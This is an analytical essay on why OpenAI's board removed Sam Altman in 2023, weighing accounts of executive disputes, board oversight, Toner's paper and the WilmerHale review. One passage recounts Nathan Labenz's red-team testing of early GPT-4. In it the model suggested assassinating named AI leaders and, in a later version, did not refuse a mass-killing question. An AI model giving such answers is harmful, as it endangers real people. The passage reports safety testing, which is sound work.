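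Altman became chief executive a year before OpenAI sold its first product. His colleagues were already fighting over who ran research, and accusing him of giving different people different answers, when OpenAI had almost nothing to sell. These early disputes are probably the best evidence that the Pachocki quarrel could have happened without ChatGPT.

Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he had tended "to be too much of a conflict avoider", especially early in his career. That explanation fits the Amodei episode well. A manager who dislikes refusing people may leave a demand unanswered for months, or let two ambitious scientists each believe that he has won. Sue Yoon, a former director, thought Altman was so caught up in his own beliefs that he could persuade himself of whatever he was telling people at the time, and she did not see him as a schemer.

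Both explanations make deliberate deceit less likely, but neither would have helped Sutskever or Pachocki much, because they needed to know which of them was in charge. The explanation about avoiding conflict is also convenient for Altman, because it turns an accusation of lying into one of excessive kindness. Wang reported that Altman said at the trial there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board, but what he told his executives was a separate matter.

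### Murati's complaints

Murati was unhappy with Altman's management before ChatGPT was released. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which Field quotes at length, she wrote that "constant panic" over projects, people and goals was producing "chaos and churn". She apparently gave the document directly to Altman. Murati wrote that people talked about focus, but the company tried to "do-everything and do it fast" because it was repeatedly pressured to change priorities and move staff between projects.

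She also objected to how Altman passed on criticism. He would tell her that the company was too slow or that someone was failing, while also saying that he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong. She asked him to come to her first when he was worried, and to arrange detailed reviews until he understood the problem. She wrote that she didn't want to "find out from others" because it undermined the company's leadership.

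Brockman made this worse. He reported to Murati but, according to Hagey, went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), another summary of Hagey's reporting, states that Murati told the board that Altman's management style had caused years of dysfunction. Brockman could bypass her only because Altman let him, so her complaints about the two men were about the same problem. An engineer who had lost an argument with Murati could also hope to win it by persuading Brockman, which would have weakened her authority over other staff too.

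After Murati criticised Altman, he began bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings. According to thezvi's summary, he continued until Murati told him she would not share her feedback with the board. Sutskever covered the episode in a section of his memo headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback" and named Diane Yoon as the person who attended.

A human resources manager can have a good reason to attend a tense meeting, since a witness protects both people. The claim that Yoon stopped coming once Murati promised to keep quiet is what makes her attendance look like retaliation. Yoon could have confirmed or denied this, but Sutskever testified that he never spoke to her or thought to. He also did not recall any other director discussing whether to contact her. Without Yoon's account, the claim depends largely on Murati's. It is also unclear whether the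 meetings followed the 2022 document or later criticism.

Murati made much the same complaints under oath, in the recorded deposition that the jury in *Musk v. Altman* watched. According to The Standard, she testified that Altman had pitted executives against one another and undermined her role as technology chief. Her 2022 document makes her testimony more credible, because she wrote it more than a year before the board dismissed Altman and two years before she left OpenAI. She wrote it for Altman and proposed ways for him to improve, which suggests she was trying to make the relationship work.

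### How much was about products?

In *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, Al-Sibai took Hagey's reporting to mean that power struggles were ultimately behind the dismissal. Thezvi attributed it to ordinary misconduct by a chief executive and rejected the idea that safety concerns had caused it. Hao and Warzel had described two camps, one commercial and one worried about AI's dangers.

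The alliances make more sense as a dispute over rank and management than as one between products and research. Murati ran product work, yet she gave Sutskever most of the screenshots for his case against Altman. Pachocki, who like Sutskever had spent his career on research, resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal. Brockman pushed for commercialisation but was also close to the research, and Sutskever's notes on the Pachocki episode refer to "joint work with Greg and Jakub".

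Murati's case offers more evidence of commercial pressure. In her 2022 document, she wrote that the company's most frequently cited goal was $100 million in revenue, more than three times what it took in that year. She described Altman's position as "it didn't matter how we got to this number, we needed to get there". She complained that priorities kept changing, which a manager can expect when the chief executive cares about the total and not how the company reaches it.

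But she also wrote that "doing what the users want" was not in OpenAI's DNA, which sounds more like a complaint that the company was bad at making products than a complaint that it made too many. She recorded that Altman and other executives disagreed about how important the Applied division was, but Field does not report which of them valued it more.

ChatGPT probably made Murati's problems worse. The staff more than doubled, launches came closer together, and every team wanted chips from the same supply, so unclear instructions from the top affected more people and wasted more time. The clearest example from 2023 is the dispute over safety approval for GPT-4 Turbo, shortly before the developer conference. She had distrusted Altman since before ChatGPT, but the pressure to launch made the consequences of that distrust more serious.

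No link to products has emerged in the quarrel between Sutskever and Pachocki. Neither Sutskever's testimony nor thezvi's summary mentions a product, a customer or a revenue target. It is unclear what each man wanted to do with the research. If Pachocki wanted to build the next model for ChatGPT and Sutskever wanted to slow down and study safety, then Altman's choice between them was partly a choice about products. If they wanted similar research and each wanted to lead it, the quarrel was about rank. Sutskever's phrase about how "the company would be run" could refer to either.

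Sutskever treated bad management and safety as connected problems. Fortune (2026) reported from the trial that he described Altman in his memo as setting executives against one another and lying in ways that damaged trust and productivity at the company. He also concluded that such behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". He expected OpenAI to face decisions within a few years that it had to get right, and its executives could not agree on who was supposed to make them.

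## What the board was told, and the quarrel over Helen Toner's paper

OpenAI's board could have settled the executives' quarrels, because it had the power to replace the chief executive. But the three independent directors had other jobs and relied on Altman for much of what they knew about the company. Sutskever testified that he rarely spoke to Toner or McCauley in 2023, that he saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met, and that he believed Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

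That may have been enough oversight for a small laboratory with little to sell. McCauley, who joined the board in November 2018, had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist pressure from investors. But the structure depended on executives keeping the directors informed. According to The Mendocino Voice, she testified that doubts grew about whether the board was meaningfully overseeing the business, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

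The board did not generally oppose commercial deals. In 2023 it approved Microsoft's $10 billion investment, and Shivon Zilis, a Musk adviser who had become a director in 2020, voted for it (Local News Matters, 2026). Musk's lawyers later wrote in a filing, quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), that the deal gave Microsoft 49 per cent of OpenAI's profits and the nonprofit 2 per cent until outside investors had received $261 billion. Schizer, the nonprofit expert Musk's side hired, testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value without properly assessing what it received in return. If he is right, the directors did not examine the year's most important commercial decision closely enough.

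### A tester's warning about GPT-4

OpenAI gave some customers an early look at GPT-4 in August 2022. One of them was Nathan Labenz, whose company, Waymark, used OpenAI's models. He volunteered for the red team, the group of outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, and worked on it unpaid for two months, 80 hours a week. He described what happened next in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, an essay he published within days of Altman's dismissal.

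The early model was trained only to be helpful, so it tried to satisfy any request. When Labenz posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI later gave the testers a version that was supposed to refuse dangerous requests, but it did not refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible.

Labenz still supported releasing GPT-4 because he thought the benefits far outweighed the harm. He was more worried about the next model. He asked OpenAI whether GPT-4 had to meet any set conditions before release, and the staff would not tell him. Friends who worked on AI safety suggested he talk to the board. The director he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. She was confident she could get access.

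Another tester told OpenAI about the conversation, and the company removed Labenz from the red team for talking to outsiders. When the director looked into his concerns, OpenAI staff told her not to trust him. She thanked Labenz for his feedback and said she would deal with the matter internally.

Labenz is the only source for this story, and he does not name the director. OpenAI had an ordinary reason to drop a tester who had discussed an unreleased product with friends. But Labenz had no obvious grudge, since he praised Altman in the same essay and wrote that the company had earned "a lot of trust" from him. He also blamed the director for not trying the model. She could have tested some of his claims herself in an afternoon, but had to rely on the people whose work he was criticising.

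Other directors were already paying closer attention. Toner testified that D'Angelo took his duties more seriously after the board saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in summer 2022, and she asked for the model's safety approvals that December.

### Learning about ChatGPT from Twitter

"We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said on a podcast in May 2024, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She gave more detail in a video deposition that the *Musk v. Altman* jury watched two years later, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She said she had found out from screenshots on the site and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. She took it as a sign that Altman had little interest in helping the directors oversee the company.

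Zilis told the jury that the "entire board" had expressed "extreme concern" about the lack of communication, and that this was the first complaint about Altman she raised internally. She had reasons to favour Musk, since she has four children with him and his lawyers represented her at the trial. But she also considered Altman a friend and sent him a supportive message after his dismissal. McCauley also listed Altman's failure to tell the board about ChatGPT beforehand among the incidents that led to his removal. Three former directors agreed under oath that the board did not know, and there is little reason to doubt them.

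The best defence of Altman is that OpenAI had planned a minor release. Staff expected little from ChatGPT, which ran on a less capable model than GPT-4. Altman had already shown the directors GPT-4, which OpenAI considered far more important. Boards do not usually approve every online demonstration, and the directors might never have complained if ChatGPT had attracted as few users as staff expected.

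This explains why Altman did not ask for the board's approval. But if he told directors only about the releases he expected to matter, their oversight depended on his predictions, and this one was badly wrong. He could easily have sent them a short e-mail the day before. On its own, the omission looks more like carelessness than concealment. It also happened before OpenAI had a popular product, so ChatGPT's success cannot have caused it.

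### Who owned the Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund invests in young AI companies, and OpenAI also gave them engineering help. At a dinner, other founders and investors asked D'Angelo how the fund was structured and whether it created conflicts with OpenAI's own investors. He e-mailed the board and possibly some executives to find out. According to Toner's testimony, the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned the fund.

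Board members had already been discussing whether it was fair for OpenAI to spend its engineers' time on companies whose profits might not go to OpenAI's investors. Altman's ownership of the fund also raised a question about his place on the board, where he sat as someone with no financial interest in OpenAI despite being its chief executive. Toner thought he should have told the other directors about the fund.

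Altman testified that he had never received any money from the fund. He said he had "temporarily" served as general partner, the role that legally controls an investment fund, because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI shares. Giving anyone else the position, he said, would have had bad tax consequences (Lopatto and Field, 2026, same live blog).

Toner called Altman's interest a "financial stake", but the two accounts are compatible, because someone can own a fund without taking money out of it. No evidence has emerged that Altman profited. His tax explanation for the arrangement is plausible, but it does not explain why the board had to learn about it through D'Angelo's dinner conversation.

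Altman handled another conflict more openly. When OpenAI considered a large deal to buy energy from the fusion company Helion, he and Brockman disclosed that they had invested in it and did not vote. Zilis was still uneasy because Helion had not shown that it could produce fusion power at scale, and she called the proposal "super out of left field". Altman knew how to disclose a conflict, so he may not have thought of the Startup Fund as his. The directors could not judge that until they knew who owned the fund.

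### Three empty seats

The board had nine members at the start of 2023 and lost three by the end of the summer.

- **Reid Hoffman**, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, left in March. He had co-founded a competing AI company, Inflection, and in October 2022 Sutskever wrote to colleagues that he felt "betrayed". Altman replied that Hoffman had made a careless decision but had supported OpenAI when nobody else would, and was generally a good board member.
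- **Shivon Zilis** also left in March, not long before Musk announced his own AI company. In July 2022 she had told Altman and Brockman that Musk was the father of her twins, because a news outlet was about to report it. The board let her stay. Altman testified that this was "a close call" for him and that he had kept her on partly to stay on good terms with Musk.
- **Will Hurd**, a former Republican congressman, left in the summer to run for president.

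These departures made it possible to dismiss Altman. With nine directors, the three independent directors who remained would have needed two more votes for a majority, but with six they needed only Sutskever's. He testified that he had been waiting until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", and that a series of rapid departures brought this about, though he could not remember who had left.

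The remaining directors spent months discussing replacements. They considered Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, all known for their work on AI safety. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people with commercial start-up experience instead. She agreed with a lawyer's suggestion that Altman had been dragging his feet, and said he had contributed significantly to the deadlock over adding another safety expert.

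Altman had a reasonable case for wanting more commercial experience on the board. OpenAI was becoming a large business, and Sutskever, who voted with the independent directors, later described the board as inexperienced "in board matters". But the disagreement also made Altman easier to dismiss, because the empty seats kept down the number of votes needed. Two new directors who supported him would have raised it to five.

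Altman wanted Hurd to return to the board eventually. According to Toner, he also suggested personally giving several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's campaign. She, McCauley and D'Angelo told him this seemed very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea. To Toner, the suggestion showed "total disregard for the board's independence", since a director who had taken that much money from Altman would have found it hard to judge him impartially. In Altman's favour, he raised the idea with the directors first and accepted their answer.

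### The attempt to remove D'Angelo

In April 2023 Altman e-mailed the board suggesting that D'Angelo leave because his conflict of interest had grown too large. D'Angelo's company, Quora, ran Poe, an app that gives users access to chatbots based on models from OpenAI and its competitors.

Toner was surprised because the board had already spent months working out which ties to AI companies were unacceptable, since many current and potential directors had them. It had decided to rule out anyone closely involved with a company that trained advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's. Quora used other companies' models and did not train its own. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo was causing communication problems inside OpenAI because he was both a customer and a director.

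Toner persuaded Altman to discuss the communication problem with D'Angelo before anyone tried to remove him. She later learned that Altman either had not had the conversation or had not tried to solve the problem. He had complained only that Poe used models from Anthropic. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to get rid of a director who had become more active.

Her suspicion is understandable, given that the reason kept changing. But Altman's original objection had some merit. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI mainly sold access to its models, and a company like Quora was a customer. Once OpenAI had its own chatbot with paying subscribers, Quora's Poe competed with it for users. The board's rule covered companies that trained rival models but not those that sold rival apps. ChatGPT's success had made that gap important, and Altman could have asked the directors to change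 the rule.

### What *Decoding Intentions* argued

Toner's place on the board was the next to come into question. In October 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University research institute where she worked, published *Decoding Intentions: Artificial Intelligence and Costly Signals*, which she had written with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. *Decoding Intentions* was meant to help policymakers judge whether governments and companies meant what they said about AI, and most of it had nothing to do with OpenAI. Two of its three case studies concerned military AI and governments' commitments to democratic values.

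A promise is weak evidence of someone's intentions if they lose nothing by making or breaking it. Any AI company can say that it puts safety first, whether or not it does. Outsiders have better reason to believe a company if it takes a step that an insincere company would lose too much by taking. CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that the sender cannot back down from without political, reputational or financial harm. Toner and her co-authors distinguished four kinds.

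| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | if it breaks a public commitment | promising publicly to test models |
| Sunk costs | at the start | building expensive testing facilities |
| Installment costs | in the future | allowing continuing checks on how AI chips are used |
| Reducible costs | at the start, though later actions can offset some of the cost | investing in models that are easier to interpret |

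The passage that caused the trouble came in the third case study, on companies that release large language models. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. Toner and her co-authors wrote that by waiting, Anthropic had shown its willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". They treated the delay as an example of installment costs, because Anthropic gave up potential business for as long as it waited. Elsewhere they mentioned criticism of OpenAI over copyright, the working conditions of people who labelled its data, and "jailbreaks", ways of getting around a model's safety rules.

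The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* took the passage to mean that OpenAI had deliberately fuelled the hype around AI. The actual wording, "appeared to spur", is milder because it describes an effect on other companies without accusing OpenAI of intending it. Labenz thought the analysis in Toner's paper was mild by any standard.

The example only partly fits the theory of costly signals. Anthropic did make a sacrifice. According to NDTV, Dario Amodei said in 2026 that the company had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out, and that it gave up a lead in the market by not releasing it, for fear of starting an arms race. But a signal works only if other people can see it, and few outsiders knew in 2022 that Anthropic had a chatbot to hold back. Anthropic also held back only briefly once a competitor had moved first, releasing Claude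 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT.

Toner was also judging a launch that she said she had first heard about on Twitter. The passage revealed nothing she had learned as a director.

### Altman's objection and the calls to directors

Altman asked to speak to Toner after the paper came out. She testified that he was "concerned about the content of the paper" while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, was investigating OpenAI. He reportedly also complained that she had criticised OpenAI's approach to safety while praising a rival's.

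His concern about the FTC was reasonable. Investigators could have quoted a sitting director's criticism against the company, and it would have carried more weight than an outsider's. A director of an ordinary business who publicly praised a competitor's judgement over her own company's would expect complaints. But Toner's legal duty was to a mission of benefiting humanity, and she had written the paper as a researcher at Georgetown. Whether she acted properly depends largely on whether an OpenAI director owed loyalty to the company's reputation as well as to that mission.

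Sutskever agreed with Altman about the paper. He testified that he found it "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He remembered the praise for Anthropic but not what Toner had criticised. He discussed Toner's possible departure from the board with Altman and "at least at one point" supported it. By then he had been considering Altman's removal for about a year, and he may have been hiding that from Altman. But he probably meant his criticism of the paper, because he repeated it under oath two years later.

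Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, hinted at a more serious problem when she questioned Sutskever about Toner's connections to Anthropic. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, and had taken over his seat on OpenAI's board in 2021. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy had also given Georgetown $55 million to set up CSET. These ties help explain why colleagues might have seen the passage as more than an academic example, but they don't show that Toner wrote it to help Anthropic.

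Altman then spoke to directors one at a time about replacing Toner. When they compared notes, they found that he had told some of them that others supported her removal when they did not, according to Charles Duhigg's New Yorker account, relayed by The Decoder. Duhigg relied on an unnamed person familiar with the events, but McCauley later confirmed an important part of the story under oath. She answered yes when a lawyer asked whether one incident behind Altman's dismissal was his false claim that she had said Toner should "obviously" leave the board.

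McCauley's supposed opinion could have decided the matter. If Brockman sided with Altman and Sutskever kept to his earlier view, they had three of the six votes and needed one more. Her apparent support might also have persuaded D'Angelo, or convinced Toner that she should resign. The three independent directors could at least block a decision if they voted together, but Toner's departure would have left two of them on a board of five.

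Altman reportedly admitted that his approach had been "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. He described the discussions as "very normal and healthy boardroom debate" and thought some directors were inexperienced and intimidated by their responsibilities. Chief executives sometimes lobby to replace directors, and with Sutskever's support he could truthfully say he was not alone in wanting Toner to go. No recording of his conversation with McCauley has come out, so he may also have mistaken a polite reply from her for agreement. But a polite reply is weak grounds for the word "obviously", and the mistake would again have favoured what Altman wanted.

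Toner described it more harshly in 2024, when she said that Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her out. She said the directors were "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him" by the time he made those calls, and she did not claim that the quarrel over her paper had turned them against him.

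## Why the board removed Altman

The directors were already discussing whether to dismiss Altman when he tried to move Toner off the board in autumn 2023. Toner testified that the discussion began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns, Robertson and colleagues reported. She also told the jury there was "no one single cause", as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026).

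Others emphasize a single cause. Hao and Warzel described a clash over products and safety. The former directors say they lost trust in Altman, and some of his allies describe a struggle for control. Much of the evidence, including the memos in which Sutskever set out his case, fits more than one of these explanations.

### From a private conversation to a vote

Sutskever complained to Toner about Altman's management, then talked to McCauley and D'Angelo. Farrow and Marantz report that the four secretly discussed for weeks whether Altman and Brockman were fit to run OpenAI. Sutskever told the other three what he thought of Altman before he put anything in writing. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked whether he had screenshots, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

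Sutskever sent his memos only to the independent directors, using disappearing e-mails because he feared a leak. He testified that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever thought the right response to the memos was "termination".

Field reports that on 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the board remove a director by written consent, without a meeting or warning, so these four of the six directors could act without telling the other two, Altman and Brockman.

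Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race the next day when Sutskever invited him to a video call and read out a short statement dismissing him. Brockman learned soon afterwards that he had lost his board seat, and resigned from the company within hours. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only moments beforehand.

The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications". It gave no examples, on legal advice. In a second statement that Sunday, which Field quotes, the directors wrote that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

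Sutskever later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Wang reported that, at the trial, Sutskever described the situation as a "Hail Mary", a term for a desperate long pass at the end of an American football game. The directors had some reason to hurry, because if Altman had replaced Toner with a supporter, the other three would have been one vote short of removing him.

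### How long Sutskever had been considering it

Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for "at least a year" before the dismissal. That would put the start in mid-November 2022, about two weeks before ChatGPT came out, or earlier. He was estimating from memory almost two years after the events, so he could be wrong by some months. The date of Murati's written complaints to Altman, 30 September 2022, is more certain. According to Reuters, Sutskever said he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

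Sutskever seems to have had doubts about Altman for a year or more but worked on the memos for a much shorter time. Reuters reported that he spent about a year gathering evidence, which probably confuses the two. In his deposition, he rejected the word "planning" because removing Altman had not seemed feasible with the earlier board, and he said he collected screenshots after the directors asked for them.

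Ilya Sutskever's doubts about Altman predated ChatGPT's commercial success, though that success may have strengthened them. By his account, he acted in autumn 2023 because departures from the board had finally given him a possible majority.

### What the memos alleged and who checked

Published accounts differ on the length of the memos. Sutskever's memo about Altman, an exhibit in the lawsuit, was 52 pages long. Farrow and Marantz describe about 70 pages of Slack messages, human resources documents and explanatory text. Sutskever also wrote a memo criticising Brockman, and the larger figure probably covers both, which would make the Brockman memo about 18 pages long. At the time of the deposition, Sutskever's lawyers had a copy of the Brockman memo but had not given it to Musk's side.

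Sutskever opened his memo on Altman by accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He said he wanted to "paint a picture" from many small incidents. Altman had apparently offered the same job to two people, told conflicting stories about who would appear on a live stream and misled colleagues about safety requirements. Small incidents can reasonably be used to show a pattern, but most of the evidence for them has to be sound.

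Most, and possibly all, of the screenshots came from Murati. She also supplied text messages between Altman and Brockman, and her own written criticism of Altman. Some of the images were phone photographs, apparently taken to avoid leaving traces on company devices. When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo with Sutskever, he admitted that he had not spoken to several people who could have confirmed or denied what Murati told him.

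| Allegation | Sutskever's source | Who could have confirmed it | Did he ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer | Lightcap | No |
| Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Brockman | No |
| Altman misstated a legal opinion about GPT-4 Turbo | Murati's screenshots | Jason Kwon | No |
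| Altman retaliated against Murati for her feedback | Murati | Diane Yoon, head of human resources | No |

Sutskever testified that it had not occurred to him to check, because "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me". He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to other people, including Bob McGrew, but did not know whether they had.

The unchecked claim about Altman's departure from Y Combinator reached the directors third-hand, but Farrow and Marantz later found considerable support for it. Several founders and partners, along with documents from the time, indicated that his departure was not entirely voluntary. Paul Graham, the firm's co-founder, told colleagues that Altman "had been lying to us all the time". But Graham has said publicly that the firm only wanted Altman to choose between it and OpenAI, and Altman denies being fired.

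Murati told the two reporters that everything she had shared with the board was accurate. The directors also spoke to her themselves, and Toner testified that those conversations were a significant factor in their decision. Murati was Sutskever's main source, so the conversations let the directors question her but did not give them another source.

The memos' weaknesses do less damage to the directors' case because the directors also had other evidence. Toner had seen for herself that approvals were missing for GPT-4 features, McCauley knew what she had and had not said about Toner, and D'Angelo's e-mails had revealed who owned the Startup Fund. According to Farrow and Marantz, Toner and McCauley took the memos as confirmation of what they already believed. That made them less likely to look for evidence in Altman's favor.

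### Was it about products and safety?

Bloomberg's reporting at the time supported Hao and Warzel's account. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that Altman and the board had disagreed about commercialisation, safety and the speed of development, according to Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe*. The journalists Kara Swisher and Alex Heath reported that opposition to Altman's pursuit of profit came to a head at the developer conference on 6 November. The directors were already discussing his dismissal by then, so the conference cannot have started the conflict, though it may have added to it.

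Other press reports linked the dismissal to Q*, a secret research project whose AI could reportedly solve grade-school maths problems. Nothing in the former directors' reported testimony supports this.

The connection between safety review and the dismissal is better documented. TechCrunch counted Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India among the "red flags" that led the board to fire Altman. Murati's text messages from that weekend also suggest that the directors were thinking about more than ordinary management. Field reports that early on Monday she told Altman the directors didn't care if everyone quit and didn't want his "hand on agi". She was paraphrasing people she had just been arguing with, but she wrote this within three days of the dismissal, and it closely resembles Sutskever's remark about Altman's "finger on the button".

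Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, became interim chief executive on Sunday 19 November after the board removed Altman. He wrote that he had checked the directors' reasons before accepting the job. "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety," he added in a postscript, and its reasoning was "completely different". Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) printed the full statement.

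Shear had publicly supported slowing down work on advanced AI, so he had no obvious reason to hide a safety motive he might have shared. But he had considered the job for only a few hours, and he needed to reassure staff, customers and Microsoft. He also could have left out the word "specific" if safety had played no part. His statement is consistent with the directors having no dispute over a particular model but worrying about who would control later ones.

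Shear also wrote that he would not have taken the job "without board support for commercializing our awesome models". The directors needed a chief executive urgently and may have agreed to more than they wanted. But they had also approved Microsoft's $10 billion investment earlier that year. Directors determined to stop OpenAI from selling products would be unlikely to have approved that investment or accepted Shear's condition.

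Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related", which is also evidence against a dispute over products. She had wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully, according to the Khaleej Times. That is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's statement that he and Murati had long discussed removing Altman. She may have discussed it without agreeing with Sutskever, or changed her mind when she saw that the company might collapse.

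Murati did not vote, so her motives were not necessarily the board's. One of her management complaints concerned what Altman had told her about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. This could reasonably be a management problem to her and a safety problem to a director responsible for safety.

### The WilmerHale review

The most formal evidence that the board did not remove Altman over safety comes from a review that OpenAI itself commissioned. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, oversaw the review. In December 2023 they chose the law firm WilmerHale, with Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin as the lead lawyers (OpenAI, 2023). The firm interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents.

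In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings. The law firm concluded that the board removed Altman because of a loss of trust between them, not because of concerns about "product safety or security, the pace of development", the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. The firm found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted too quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

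The summary that OpenAI used to support Altman also supports the directors. WilmerHale found that the directors' public statement accurately described their decision and reasons. Taylor told reporters that the firm had concluded the directors acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The review did not find that Altman had been honest with them. A person close to the review told Farrow and Marantz that it had not found him to be "a George Washington cherry tree of integrity", a reference to the legend that Washington, as a boy, could not tell a lie.

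It also contradicts the story some of Altman's allies told. Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications adviser who helped Altman that weekend, described the dismissal as a coup by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good and often treats AI as a threat to human survival. If the pace of development did not drive the decision, that story is as doubtful as the one told by staff who thought products were crowding out safety.

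Outsiders cannot check the findings, because WilmerHale did not write a report. People involved told Farrow and Marantz that the firm only briefed Taylor and Summers orally, although OODA Loop states that the lawyers "submitted their report". The firm kept to oral briefings partly on the advice of the two directors' personal lawyers. Taylor said the briefings made a written report unnecessary. Private companies sometimes avoid written findings to limit their legal liability. But OpenAI was a nonprofit in the middle of a public scandal, and many of its executives expected a detailed account. Shear had promised an independent investigator and "a full report" when he took over. OpenAI published about 800 words, whereas a law firm hired by the ride-hailing company Uber released a 13-page summary of a comparable investigation in 2017.

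Six people close to the inquiry told Farrow and Marantz that it seemed designed to limit transparency. Some said the investigators did not at first contact important people at the company. Others were reluctant to criticise Altman because they thought the firm had done too little to protect their anonymity. One employee recalled that the lawyers asked about the board drama and not about "the history of his integrity". He believed they wanted to acquit Altman. According to Farrow and Marantz, the lawyers spent much of their effort looking for clear crimes, which nobody on the old board had alleged.

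The review's independence is also open to question. During the negotiations over his return, Altman texted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to propose a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, after which "bret handles the investigation". The board and the review turned out much as he had suggested. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he believed all the directors who joined later had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie".

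Some of the lawyers defended the review as independent and comprehensive. Sutskever, whom they interviewed, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent, though he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

The summary is more reliable about the old board's motives than its critics' complaints might suggest. It agrees with what the directors wrote at the time and with what Shear wrote before Taylor or Summers joined the board. These sources are not fully independent, since they all depend on what the old directors said about themselves. The summary is much weaker evidence about whether Altman deserved to lose his job, because OpenAI published the conclusion without the facts behind it.

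The finding about product safety is also narrower than it may seem. A director who learns that two features lack approval may conclude only that she can no longer believe the chief executive when he tells her something is approved, not that the features are dangerous. WilmerHale could correctly classify that as lost trust, even though the subject was safety.

### Was it about trust?

The former directors have given nearly the same reason for more than two years, adding examples over time. They wrote in November 2023 that Altman had not been candid, Toner repeated this on a podcast in 2024, and she and McCauley described similar concerns under oath in 2026. Bloomberg reported that the jury heard of a pattern involving Altman's "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". This consistency suggests that the directors did not invent the reason afterward, since people who do so often change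 their explanation as new facts come out.

The board had some interest in basing its case on candour, because that complaint is easier to defend in public than an objection to OpenAI's most profitable products and does not require technical proof. But the three independent directors held no shares in the company, and other people or documents support most of the specific incidents they described. Sutskever did hold shares, so a dismissal that damaged OpenAI could have cost him money.

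A tense call with Altman after his dismissal seems to have made the directors more certain. They pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception. According to people on the call, he repeatedly said the situation was messed up and told them, "I can't change my personality." One director took this to mean he would keep lying. Altman does not recall the exchange, but told Farrow and Marantz he may have meant that he tries to be a unifying force. The call came after the vote, so it cannot have contributed to the decision, and Altman's words are not clearly a confession.

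Wang reported that Altman told the jury he had not been aware of some of the specific accusations. This is believable, because the directors never put their case to him before they voted. They feared that, if warned, he would turn colleagues against them. Their secrecy also kept them from learning which incidents he could have explained.

Lost trust explains the decision better than either alternative. By itself, though, it does not explain why small deceptions seemed serious enough to dismiss the head of an $86 billion company. Reid Hoffman, a former director, called around that weekend looking for evidence of embezzlement or sexual harassment and "just found nothing". Without misconduct of that kind, most companies' boards would probably not have fired him.

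### Was it a struggle for control?

Altman's defenders thought Sutskever simply wanted Altman's job, and they could cite the quarrel over Jakub Pachocki as a personal grievance. According to press reports from November 2023, Altman also reduced Sutskever's role in October, and Sutskever then appealed to directors for support.

That demotion may have made Sutskever act sooner, but he had been considering removing Altman for much longer. He also did not take Altman's job, which the directors gave to Murati and then, two days later, to Shear. If he wanted control of research, replacing Altman with Murati was an uncertain way to get it, since she already oversaw research.

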